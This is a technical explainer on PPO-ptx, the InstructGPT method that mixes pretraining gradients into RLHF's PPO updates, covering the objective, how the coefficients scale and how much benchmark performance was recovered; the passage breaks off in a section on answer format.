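# Mixing pretraining or supervised loss into PPO updates for language models (PPO-ptx)

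## How RLHF training works and why a model can lose skills in it

PPO-ptx is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give responses people prefer. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) introduced it along with InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3-based models that preceded ChatGPT. Ordinary RLHF made GPT-3 much better at following instructions but lowered its scores on several standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation. PPO-ptx adds a second training signal from GPT-3's original training text to restore those scores.

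### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the reward model

Pretraining, the first stage, uses a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns most of what it can do with language, from French grammar to simple arithmetic, as a by-product of predicting text. Pretraining also uses most of the computation. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), while the supervised stage that followed took 4.9.

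A pretrained model continues text, so it often answers requests poorly. For example, when GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote a list of more story prompts, presumably because such lists are common online.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains on these demonstrations with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The result is the SFT model. For InstructGPT, the demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, some written by OpenAI's contractors and the rest submitted by its customers.

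Demonstrations are slow to write, and comparing finished responses is easier. So the next stage collects comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model: a language model whose last layer they had replaced, so that it gives a prompt $x$ and a response a single numerical score $r$. Training fits the scores to the rankings through the formula

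$$P(\text{a person prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Only differences matter, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale until the human demonstrations averaged zero.

The reward model only roughly approximates human judgment. In a cross-validation test, it predicted the choices of people whose rankings it had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of people it had never seen 69.6% of the time. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so there was not much room to do better. But training that optimizes heavily for the reward model's score will also reinforce the reward model's mistakes.

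### Sampling, scoring and small updates

The last stage is reinforcement learning. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general algorithm introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), not one designed for language models. In each round, the model writes a response to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores the responses, and PPO changes the weights slightly to make the tokens of better responses more probable and those of worse responses less probable. The updated model then responds to the next batch. An episode is one prompt with one response and its score. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 episodes in batches of 512, or about 500 rounds, over some 31,000 different prompts, so each prompt came up about eight times. These prompts needed no human labels because the reward model scored the responses.

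"Better" here means better than expected. A further network, the value model, predicts from the text so far what score the response will get, and the gap between outcome and prediction is the advantage, $A$. A positive advantage is a reason to make a token more probable. PPO then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

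where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the prompt with everything written before that token, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the batch and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the model after the current changes. The ratio $\rho_t$ starts at 1, and the clip function holds it between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$.

InstructGPT used $\varepsilon = 0.2$. For a token that had a probability of 10% when the model wrote it, a positive advantage means the objective stops growing once the probability reaches 12%, so raising it further in this round gains nothing. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops growing once the probability falls to 8%. The minimum in the formula caps only changes that improve the objective. If an update accidentally lowers the probability of a token with positive advantage to 5%, the objective falls by the full amount and the next step raises the probability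 again.

The clip only removes the incentive for a large move within one round. Each new round sets $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to the model the last round produced, so 500 small moves in the same direction can carry the model far from where it began.

### The KL penalty

Something else has to limit the total distance, and in RLHF this is usually the KL penalty, a deduction from the reward. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the SFT model as a reference. After the model in training has written a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, they compare how probable that response is under the two models and subtract:

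$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Averaged over many responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the deduction, and InstructGPT used 0.02. Suppose a response is 100 tokens long and the model in training makes each token 10% more probable than the SFT model does. The logarithm is then about 9.5 and the deduction about 0.19. On the reward model's scale, a gap of 0.19 between two responses gives the higher-scoring one about a 55% chance of being preferred, compared with 50% for equal scores.

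Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) write in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that the penalty keeps the model from settling too early on a single way of responding, and that it keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

The penalty compares the two models only on the prompts in the reinforcement learning set and the responses that the model in training writes to them. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that a divergence taken in this direction is large when the new model favours text to which the reference assigns low probability. The penalty is much smaller when the new model stops doing something the reference did. If the SFT model split its responses evenly between two styles and the new model used only one of them, with everything else unchanged, the logarithm would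 be $\log 2$, or 0.69, and the deduction would be 0.014. Changes in the model's behaviour on kinds of input that never appear among the prompts add nothing to the penalty.

### Why training on some prompts changes the rest

A language model uses the same weights to write marketing emails and to translate sentences, so an update that improves the emails also changes the translations. Neither the reward nor the KL penalty measures this side effect unless the batch includes translation prompts.

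InstructGPT's prompts covered only part of what GPT-3 could do. They came from OpenAI API customers, and more than 96% of the data was in English. In the comparison data, which came largely from the same customers, 45.6% of prompts asked for open-ended writing and 11.2% for brainstorming. Only 2.6% asked the model to answer questions from a given text, and 1.9% to extract information from one.

RLHF can also have good side effects. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its training. For example, it wrote a story in French about a frog, which GPT-3 had failed to do. But it translated French into English worse than GPT-3 did. In both cases, training on mostly English requests changed how the model handled French, and nothing in the objective determined whether the change would help.

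Supervised training on a narrow task can also make a model lose a related skill. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which a model had to follow directions through city streets. They trained it on absolute directions such as "north" and then tested it on relative ones such as "left". Its accuracy per step on relative directions was 80.8% before training. It fell to 1.3% after supervised training but rose to 91.8% after reinforcement learning. The experiment covers only one pair of tasks, and its reward came from a checkable rule rather than a model of human preferences, so it does not overturn the InstructGPT result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always cause skill loss.

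### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance a model loses on other tasks because it was trained to follow human preferences. It is a concern partly because developers and customers have a reason to use an unaligned model if the aligned version performs worse. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a training method that would not create this incentive.

They first reported losses on four public benchmarks.

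| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (version 2) | Answer a question from a background paragraph, or reply that the answer is not there | F1 |
| DROP | Answer a question that takes counting, comparing or arithmetic over a passage | F1 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most sensible continuation of a short description of everyday events | Accuracy |
| WMT 2015 French to English | Translate a French sentence | BLEU |

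F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. A typical DROP item gives the share of a city's population in each age group and asks which group was the second largest. The model has to find the figures, rank them and reply "25 to 44". HellaSwag compares the average probability the model assigns to the tokens of each candidate continuation, without having the model write anything.

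There are two common ways to test a model on such questions. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps a line of instruction, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt begins with solved examples, which are four other passages with their questions and answers for DROP and fifteen sentence pairs for translation. Neither method changes the model's weights. The examples only show the model what sort of answer the test expects.

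The measured decline in skill depends on whether the test is zero-shot or few-shot, and on which model is the baseline. In the zero-shot test on DROP, the largest GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8, and the model after ordinary PPO 13.1. The decline is about 14 points from GPT-3 but under 3 from the SFT model, so most of the damage seems to come from the supervised stage. In the few-shot test the scores were 35.3, 35.9 and 27.8, so the SFT model lost nothing and the whole decline of 7 or 8 points came in the reinforcement learning stage.

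The form of the answers probably explains part of the difference. F1 favours a bare phrase, and the test cut off every answer at the first line break. A model that has learned to reply to customers in full sentences will lose points even if it has read the passage correctly. Four examples of short answers can get it to answer in the expected form again. The difference that remains with these examples looks more like a loss of ability, although few-shot scores also depend on how well a model picks up a pattern from examples, which training can weaken too.

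HellaSwag is a useful check because the model picks an answer instead of writing one, so its writing style can't lower its score. In the few-shot test, GPT-3 chose correctly 79.1% of the time, the SFT model 74.1% and the PPO model 75.9%. The PPO model therefore scored about three points below GPT-3 but slightly above the SFT model.

InstructGPT's PPO models started from a different SFT model than the one they are compared with in these results. The comparison model was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, while the starting model was trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The published scores do not separate the effect of this difference from the effect of PPO. GPT-3, from which all these models were trained, is the cleaner baseline for the whole procedure, though a comparison with it cannot show which stage did the harm.

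Earlier work on the alignment tax had already shown this dependence on prompting. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested a much lighter form of alignment, a prompt that sets the model up as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and compared evaluation scores with and without it. The prompt lowered scores only slightly, and hardly at all for the larger models. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the formatting of the question changed the score much more than the prompt did.

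## The PPO-ptx objective and how one update is computed

PPO-ptx keeps the reward and the KL penalty of ordinary RLHF and adds one more quantity: how probable the model finds text from GPT-3's pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues give the full objective as Equation 2 of their paper, and training tries to make it as large as possible:

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi}}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(x)\right]$$

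The symbols have these meanings:

- $\phi$ is the set of weights that training changes, and $\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi$ is the model with those weights.
- $(x,y)\sim D_{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi}$ is a prompt $x$ from the reinforcement learning set with a response $y$ that the model in training has written to it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such pairs.
- $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. Its own weights, $\theta$, stay fixed.
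- $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the frozen reference model, and $\beta$, which is 0.02, scales the KL penalty.
- $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the dataset on which GPT-3 trained.
- $\log \pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(x)$ is the log-probability of a passage from that dataset, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.
- $\gamma$, which is 27.8, sets the weight of the pretraining term.

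In the first average, $x$ is a customer's prompt, while in the second it is a passage of pretraining text, with no prompt or response. If $\gamma$ is 0, the second average drops out and only PPO remains.

The first average depends on responses that the language model writes itself, and the reward model only gives a number for each finished response, so there is no simple formula for how a change in the weights would change the score. PPO uses its clipped objective as a workable substitute, which is why the clip does not appear in Equation 2. The second average is over fixed passages, so the training program can calculate directly how each weight affects their probability, exactly as in pretraining.

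### The starting model

The model in training and the frozen reference start out identical. Ouyang and colleagues made this starting model by training GPT-3 for two epochs on the human demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. They used a batch size of 32 for the 1.3B and 6B parameter models and 8 for the 175B model. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the end of training. They tried several peak values and picked one that gave low loss on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text. They chose the SFT model used as a baseline in their results by its reward model score instead.

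This stage used little pretraining text. Two passes over about 13,000 demonstrations make about 26,000 examples, so if the 10% share counts examples, it is a little under 3,000 passages. PPO-ptx later uses about 2 million passages.

There is fairly little evidence for the 10% mix. Ouyang and colleagues compared starting models trained for one and two epochs with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining data, and asked people to rate the resulting PPO models. The 10% mix stood out, but they wrote that the results did not seem sensitive to these choices. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user named BramVanroy asked whether anyone had tested the mix again. The person who answered knew of no public test, and suspected that the mix mattered less for chat models, whose developers care more about human ratings than academic benchmarks.

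The main runs without the pretraining term also started from a model fine-tuned on this mix, which includes some pretraining text. Comparing PPO with PPO-ptx therefore measures the effect of using pretraining text during reinforcement learning.

### One update, step by step

A round begins with 512 prompts. The model being trained samples a response of up to about 1,000 tokens for each prompt. The program stores the probability the model gave each sampled token, which PPO later uses as $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

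The reward model then scores each finished response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token. For example, a 100-token response with a total penalty of 0.19 loses about 0.0019 per token. If the reward model scores it 1.20, its total reward is 1.01.

The next step is to decide how much credit each token deserves. Zheng and colleagues describe the usual method, generalized advantage estimation. With $V(s_t)$ as the value model's forecast of the reward still to come, it first computes how much the outlook changed at each token:

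$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$. It is only the KL deduction for every token except the last, which also receives the reward model's score. The general formula also discounts later rewards, but InstructGPT applied no discount. If a token raises the forecast from 0.60 to 0.75, its $\delta$ is about 0.148 after the KL deduction.

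The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead to look when computing a token's advantage. When $\lambda$ is 0, the advantage is only the change in forecast at that token, so its accuracy depends heavily on the value model. When $\lambda$ is 1, the advantage is the total reward from that token on minus the forecast, which is accurate on average but noisy. In the example, the forecast before the first token is 0.60 and the total is 1.01, so with $\lambda = 1$ the first token's advantage is 0.41.

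The program now splits the 512 episodes at random into eight minibatches of 64 and updates the weights once for each. For each minibatch, it computes the gradient of PPO's clipped objective, a list of numbers showing how the objective would respond to a small change in each weight. It adds this gradient to the gradient buffer, which holds a running total for each weight. Then it takes 512 random passages from GPT-3's training data, computes the gradient of their log-likelihood, multiplies it by 27.8 and adds the result to the same buffer. After both gradients have been added, the optimizer uses the total to update the weights.

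In simplified form, with the details of the value model left out:

```text
for each batch of 512 prompts:
    responses = sample(policy, prompts)
    logp_old  = token log-probabilities under policy
    logp_ref  = token log-probabilities under frozen reference

    reward = -0.02 * (logp_old - logp_ref)        # one value per token
    reward[last token] += reward_model(prompts, responses)
    advantage = estimate_advantages(reward, value_model)

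    for each of 8 random minibatches of 64 episodes:
        clear gradient buffer

        ratio    = exp(logp(policy, responses) - logp_old)
        ppo_loss = -min(ratio * advantage,
                        clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) * advantage)
        add gradient of ppo_loss to buffer

        text     = 512 random passages of pretraining data
        ptx_loss = -logp(policy, text)
        add 27.8 * gradient of ptx_loss to buffer

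        optimizer step on policy
        update value_model
```

The losses have minus signs because optimizers conventionally make a loss smaller, while Equation 2 is something to make larger.

Adding the gradients before the step matters because Ouyang and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have recently been. If the pretraining gradient had its own Adam optimizer, multiplying it by 27.8 would change very little, because the division would cancel the factor. When the two gradients are added first, the factor determines how much each contributes to the direction of the step. Because the division also cancels any factor applied to the total, coefficients of 1 on the PPO gradient and 27.8 on the pretraining gradient lead to almost the same step as coefficients of 0.036 and 1.

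PPO's clip does not apply to the pretraining gradient. Because that gradient updates the same weights, it can move the probability of a response token past the clip's limits in either direction.

### Batches, minibatches and passages

Each minibatch pairs 64 episodes with 512 passages, a pretraining data ratio of 8. A batch has eight minibatches, or 512 episodes and 4,096 passages. A full run of 256,000 episodes takes 500 batches, which use 2,048,000 passages over 4,000 optimizer steps. The run reuses its prompts, but passages drawn at random from a dataset as large as GPT-3's should rarely repeat.

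The imbalance may be larger when counted in tokens. The models could read about 2,000 tokens at once, so a minibatch can hold up to about a million tokens of pretraining text, while its 64 responses can have at most about 64,000 tokens in total. Each pretraining token takes less compute than a response token, because the model does not have to generate pretraining text and the reward model does not have to score it.

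To choose the batch size, Ouyang and colleagues tried batches of 64 to 1,024 episodes on their smallest model with the pretraining term switched on, and people rated the results from 512 best. Minibatches of 32 episodes worked slightly better than 64, but the team used 64 because it made better use of their hardware.

### Log-likelihood as a KL divergence

Although the pretraining term looks quite different from the KL penalty, it is also a KL divergence in disguise. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a passage under the distribution that produced the pretraining data. The divergence from that distribution to the model is

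$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log \pi_\phi(x)]$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so changing the weights doesn't affect it. Raising the second average lowers the divergence by the same amount, so maximizing log-likelihood is the same as minimizing this divergence.

For example, suppose that after a certain phrase the next word in the data is "the" 70% of the time and "a" 30% of the time. A model that gives each word 50% gets an average log-probability of −0.693. The best possible average, from a model that gives 70% and 30%, is −0.611. The difference, 0.082, is the KL divergence, which falls to zero if training makes the model match the data.

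The KL penalty measures a divergence in the opposite direction, from the model in training to the reference, and averages over what the model in training writes. The pretraining term averages over what the data contains. To see why this matters, suppose that the reference and the data each use two styles equally often, and that the new model uses one of them less and less:

| Share the new model gives to the neglected style | Divergence as the KL penalty measures it | Divergence as the pretraining term measures it |
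|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

As the model stops using a style, the KL penalty levels off just under 0.7, because it is computed on the model's own responses, which rarely use that style. The pretraining term keeps growing, because half of the passages still use the style and the model assigns them lower and lower probability.

The inputs also differ, which may matter more than the direction. The KL penalty covers only responses to the training prompts, which are mostly English, while the pretraining term covers text from GPT-3's training data, which includes French. If an update makes ordinary French sentences less probable, the next French passage in a minibatch produces a gradient that favors making them more probable. Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising $\beta$ instead, but this did not repair the drops in benchmark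 performance.

The two constraints also have different targets. The KL penalty holds the model near the SFT model, which already follows instructions to some extent. The pretraining term pulls it towards the pretraining data, including the habits that make a pretrained model awkward to use. For example, a web page that lists story prompts trains the model to answer a request for a story with more requests, while the reward model rewards it for writing the story. The hope is that pretraining documents and user requests look different enough for one set of weights to handle both.

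### Why 27.8 does not mean 27.8 times as important

A coefficient of 27.8 seems to suggest that old web text counts for almost 28 times as much as human preferences. But the two gradients are in different units. The first step in each batch makes this easiest to see, because the ratio in PPO's objective is still 1 and the combined gradient takes a simple form:

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{\text{episodes}}\Big[\sum_t A_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{passages}}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

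where $\nabla$ means the gradient with respect to the weights and $x_{<t}$ is the part of the passage before token $t$. Both parts raise or lower the log-probabilities of tokens. In the first part, each token of a response has its advantage as its weight, which may be 0.4 or −0.4. In the second, every token of a passage has the weight $\gamma$, as if the model had written the passage itself and earned an advantage of 27.8 on every token.

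That comparison holds only if the program sums over tokens in both parts, as the formula does. A program could reasonably average per token instead, which would change the comparison greatly. The table below assumes illustrative lengths of 100 tokens for responses and 1,000 for passages, with advantages of about 0.4 in magnitude.

| Responses | Passages | Total weight per response | Total weight per passage | Passage weight relative to response weight |
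|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | Summed | 40 | 27,800 | 695 |
| Averaged | Averaged | 0.4 | 27.8 | 70 |
| Summed | Averaged | 40 | 27.8 | 0.7 |
| Averaged | Summed | 0.4 | 27,800 | 69,500 |

The same 27.8 could therefore make the passages' weight slightly smaller than the responses' or tens of thousands of times larger. Ouyang and colleagues do not state which convention they used, either in defining the objective or in their appendices on training. Equation 2 contains the log-probability of a whole passage, which taken literally means a sum over its tokens, but the code may have differed. They do seem to have averaged over passages, because they described the benefit of using more passages at the same $\gamma$ as a better estimate of the gradient. Summing over passages would also have made the term stronger.

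The convention can't be reliably inferred from the table, even though only one row gives the two parts similar weight, because the total weight is not the size of the gradient. The starting model is probably still good at predicting pretraining text, so the gradients of different passages point in many directions and mostly cancel out, and even a large multiple of the remaining gradient can be small. As reinforcement learning damages the model's predictions, the gradients of more passages point in the same direction, and the total pretraining gradient grows. The balance between the two terms therefore changes during training, even though $\gamma$ does not.

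The scale of the reward matters in the same way. If a reward model's scores were spread twice as widely and nothing else changed, the advantages from those scores would double, and keeping the same balance would take a $\gamma$ of 55.6 and a $\beta$ of 0.04. The scale depends on how the reward model was trained and how the code processes its scores. The fine-tuning library Swift can normalize rewards but doesn't by default, so two of its users can have different reward scales.

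The default starting KL coefficient also varies, from 0.001 in OpenDILab's *ppo trainer* to 0.02 in InstructGPT and 0.05 in Swift. Thinking Machines, a company with a model-training service, documents a PPO loss that is summed over all tokens. For a minibatch of 64 responses with 100 tokens each, the sum is 6,400 times as large as the average per token. If the pretraining term is computed the same way and its coefficient stays at 27.8, switching from the average to the sum therefore reduces that term's weight relative to the PPO loss by a factor of 6,400.

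The symbol $\gamma$ can mean either the pretraining coefficient or the discount factor for later rewards. In Swift, "gamma" is the discount factor, with a default of 1.0, and Zheng and colleagues also use $\gamma$ for the discount. OpenDILab calls the pretraining coefficient "ptx_coef" and sets it to 0 by default, so its trainer runs PPO alone unless the user sets a different value.

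## How much benchmark performance the pretraining term recovered

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3, the SFT model, PPO and PPO-ptx on 14 public datasets, at 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Four of the datasets measure truthfulness, toxicity or bias. The other ten test skills such as reading, translating and summarizing, and their scores show how much of the lost performance the pretraining term recovered.

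### The largest model, with worked examples

These are the few-shot scores of the 175B models on the four benchmarks where the researchers first reported performance losses, plus QuAC. A QuAC item is a series of questions about one paragraph, and the prompt includes an instruction to answer "I don't know" when the paragraph doesn't contain the answer.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of loss recovered |
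|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 191% |
| QuAC (F1) | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 | 117% |

The last column divides what the pretraining term added by what PPO alone had lost:

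$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{PPO-ptx} - \text{PPO}}{\text{GPT-3} - \text{PPO}}$$

On DROP, for example, PPO scored 7.49 points below GPT-3. PPO-ptx scored 5.56 points above PPO, so it recovered 74% of that loss.

The share of the loss recovered becomes unreliable when the loss is small. The largest PPO model lost only 3.2 points on HellaSwag, so a gain of 6.1 points counts as 191% recovery. At 6B, the loss was 0.6 points and the share is 383%. A more useful measure is the largest PPO-ptx model's 2.9-point lead over GPT-3, which is about 290 more correct answers on a test of 10,042 questions. That gap is too large to be explained by which questions happened to be on the test. It also can't be a recovery, since GPT-3 never scored that high. Ouyang and colleagues note the gain but do not explain it.

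On SQuADv2 the recovery looks complete, although the paper lists it among the tasks where PPO-ptx still lags behind GPT-3. PPO-ptx does lag at every size in the zero-shot test and at 1.3B in the few-shot test, but its few-shot scores at 6B and 175B are slightly higher than GPT-3's. The lead at 175B is 0.18 points, and chance in the choice of the 11,873 questions could move either score by about 0.4, so the two models are effectively tied at that size.

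The SQuADv2 and DROP results may also slightly overstate how well the method works, because Ouyang and colleagues used these two datasets to look for a good value of $\gamma$. Translation and QuAC are better evidence in this respect, and PPO-ptx recovered most or all of the lost performance on both.

Before training the reward model on human rankings, the researchers fine-tuned its underlying network on DROP, QuAC and seven other public datasets, "mostly for historical reasons". PPO still lowered scores on both DROP and QuAC, probably because few customers were asking for short answers about a passage.

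### Tasks with little or nothing to recover

PPO did not hurt performance on every skill. Three smaller tests at 175B, again few-shot, gave mixed results:

| Test | What the model has to do | Questions | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | Work out which person a pronoun refers to | 104 | 79.8% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| RTE | Decide whether a passage supports a conclusion | 277 | 61.4% | 71.1% | 76.5% |
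| SST | Label a snippet of text as positive or negative | 872 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 93.8% |

On WSC, GPT-3 got 83 questions right, PPO 68 and PPO-ptx 82. Performance dropped and recovered in the same way on SQuADv2, but WSC has so few questions that each answer changes the score by almost a point. RLHF improved performance on RTE, and adding the pretraining term improved it further. RLHF did not reduce performance on SST.

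Two more tests measure summarization, one on 2,354 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and the other on 2,500 Reddit posts. Both are scored by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference summaries. The published scores for the two datasets are identical to the third decimal place for all twelve models. That is almost impossible for such different texts, so someone probably copied one row into the other, leaving one dataset without a published result. If the published scores are right, they show no loss relative to GPT-3. At 175B, GPT-3 scored 0.196, PPO 0.227 and PPO-ptx 0.220.

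The appendix has other similar errors. It describes the worked examples for both summarization tests as French and English sentence pairs. It also states that the model's answer to a multiple-choice question is the option with the lowest average log-probability, which would be the least likely option under the model. The program must have picked the highest, because the score on HellaSwag, which has four options per question, is 82%. These errors cast little doubt on the main scores, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences in a single cell.

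### Without worked examples

In the zero-shot test the 175B models recovered less:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| DROP (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 168% |
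| QuAC (F1) | 42.55 | 45.22 | 34.52 | 41.60 | 88% |

DROP stands out because most of the decline from GPT-3's performance had already appeared in the SFT model, and PPO-ptx scored close to that model and far below GPT-3.

This changes how well the method seems to work, depending on the baseline. Ouyang's team measured the alignment tax from GPT-3. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) instead compares the model after RLHF with the instruction-tuned model from which RLHF started, on SQuAD, DROP, French translation and several sets of common-sense questions. If the SFT scores in the InstructGPT results serve as the baseline, the shares come out differently:

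| 175B result | Share recovered, measured from GPT-3 | Share recovered, measured from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| DROP, zero-shot | 15% | 79% |
| DROP, few-shot | 74% | 69% |
| French to English, few-shot | 76% | 120% |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 101% | 129% |

Both baselines are reasonable. A customer choosing between GPT-3 and InstructGPT cares about the whole difference between them, which the pretraining term hardly reduced on zero-shot DROP. A developer deciding whether to add the term to the reinforcement learning stage wants to know how that stage changed performance. Comparing against the SFT column only approximates this change, because PPO started from a different supervised model.

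### The smaller models

Ouyang and colleagues write that the pretraining term "mitigates these performance regressions on all datasets". They cite a chart of few-shot results, and in the few-shot test the claim holds up well. At all three sizes, PPO-ptx scored higher than PPO on SQuADv2, DROP, translation, HellaSwag and QuAC. For the zero-shot test they claim an improvement only for the 175B model, which is also correct, if barely so for DROP. A reader could easily take the sentence to cover all sizes and both kinds of prompt, and that would be a mistake. The table gives the share of the loss from GPT-3 that PPO-ptx recovered in the two smaller models:

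| Benchmark | 1.3B, few-shot | 1.3B, zero-shot | 6B, few-shot | 6B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 95% | 1% | 115% | −2% |
| DROP | 60% | 0% | 77% | −22% |
| French to English | 62% | 55% | 65% | 53% |

A negative share means that PPO-ptx scored lower than PPO. At 6B, the zero-shot DROP score was 12.34 for PPO and 10.64 for PPO-ptx, while GPT-3 scored 19.96. DROP has 9,536 questions, so a gap of 1.7 points is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. It could still come from variation between training runs, since the table has no repeated runs. On SQuADv2 at 1.3B, the zero-shot score was essentially unchanged, at 45.37 for PPO and 45.46 for PPO-ptx, while GPT-3 scored 51.97.

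On translation, by contrast, the pretraining term recovered more than half of the lost performance at every model size, with or without worked examples. This is probably because translation tests require full sentences, so a model trained to answer in sentences, as an assistant does, is at less of a disadvantage.

The largest model also had the most to recover. PPO lowered the few-shot scores of the 1.3B, 6B and 175B models by 10.8, 10.0 and 17.8 points on SQuADv2, and by 9.7, 5.5 and 13.4 points on translation. A study at Anthropic found, by contrast, that larger models were more robust. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Bai and colleagues applied RLHF, without mixing in pretraining gradients, to models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It lowered the benchmark scores of the smaller models but raised those of the 13B and 52B models on nearly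 all tests, zero-shot and few-shot.

The two companies used different base models, prompts and human ratings, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that RLHF always damages a large model's skills. The InstructGPT scores show that the pretraining term can repair such a loss, but they are little evidence of how often one occurs.

### A second test, on a Chinese model

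Zheng and colleagues ran the comparison in Chinese, using OpenChineseLLaMA, a 7B version of Meta's LLaMA model pretrained further on Chinese text. They fine-tuned it for two epochs on a million instruction examples. They then measured language understanding with few-shot prompts on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 Chinese multiple-choice questions that covers 52 subjects at four levels of difficulty.

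Their chart compares the SFT model, a model trained with PPO-max (the team's recommended combination of PPO settings) and a PPO-ptx model. The score fell after PPO, and PPO-ptx reduced the fall. The text gives the direction of both changes but not their size, so the share of the drop that PPO-ptx recovered can't be compared with InstructGPT's.

It is also unclear how the PPO-max and PPO-ptx models in the chart differ. Zheng and colleagues write that they add a pretraining loss to PPO-max "to reduce alignment tax", as InstructGPT did. If the PPO-max model in the chart had this loss, the PPO-ptx model must have differed in something else, perhaps a larger coefficient. But according to the caption, PPO caused the decline and PPO-ptx eased it, which makes sense only if the PPO-max model in the chart was trained without the loss. The second reading seems more natural. The paper refers readers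 to the released code for the detailed settings.

Like HellaSwag, C-Eval is multiple choice, so a lower score is more likely to reflect lost knowledge or reasoning than a wordier style. The baseline is the SFT model, so the result excludes any performance lost during supervised fine-tuning. It also covers only one model size and one benchmark, and the team lists the lack of a wider set of benchmarks as a limitation.

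### Lost ability or a changed answer format

Some of the performance loss on SQuADv2 and DROP may come from how the model words its answers rather than from weaker reading ability, because F1 gives higher scores to bare phrases and the test cut answers off at the first line break. This effect can be large.

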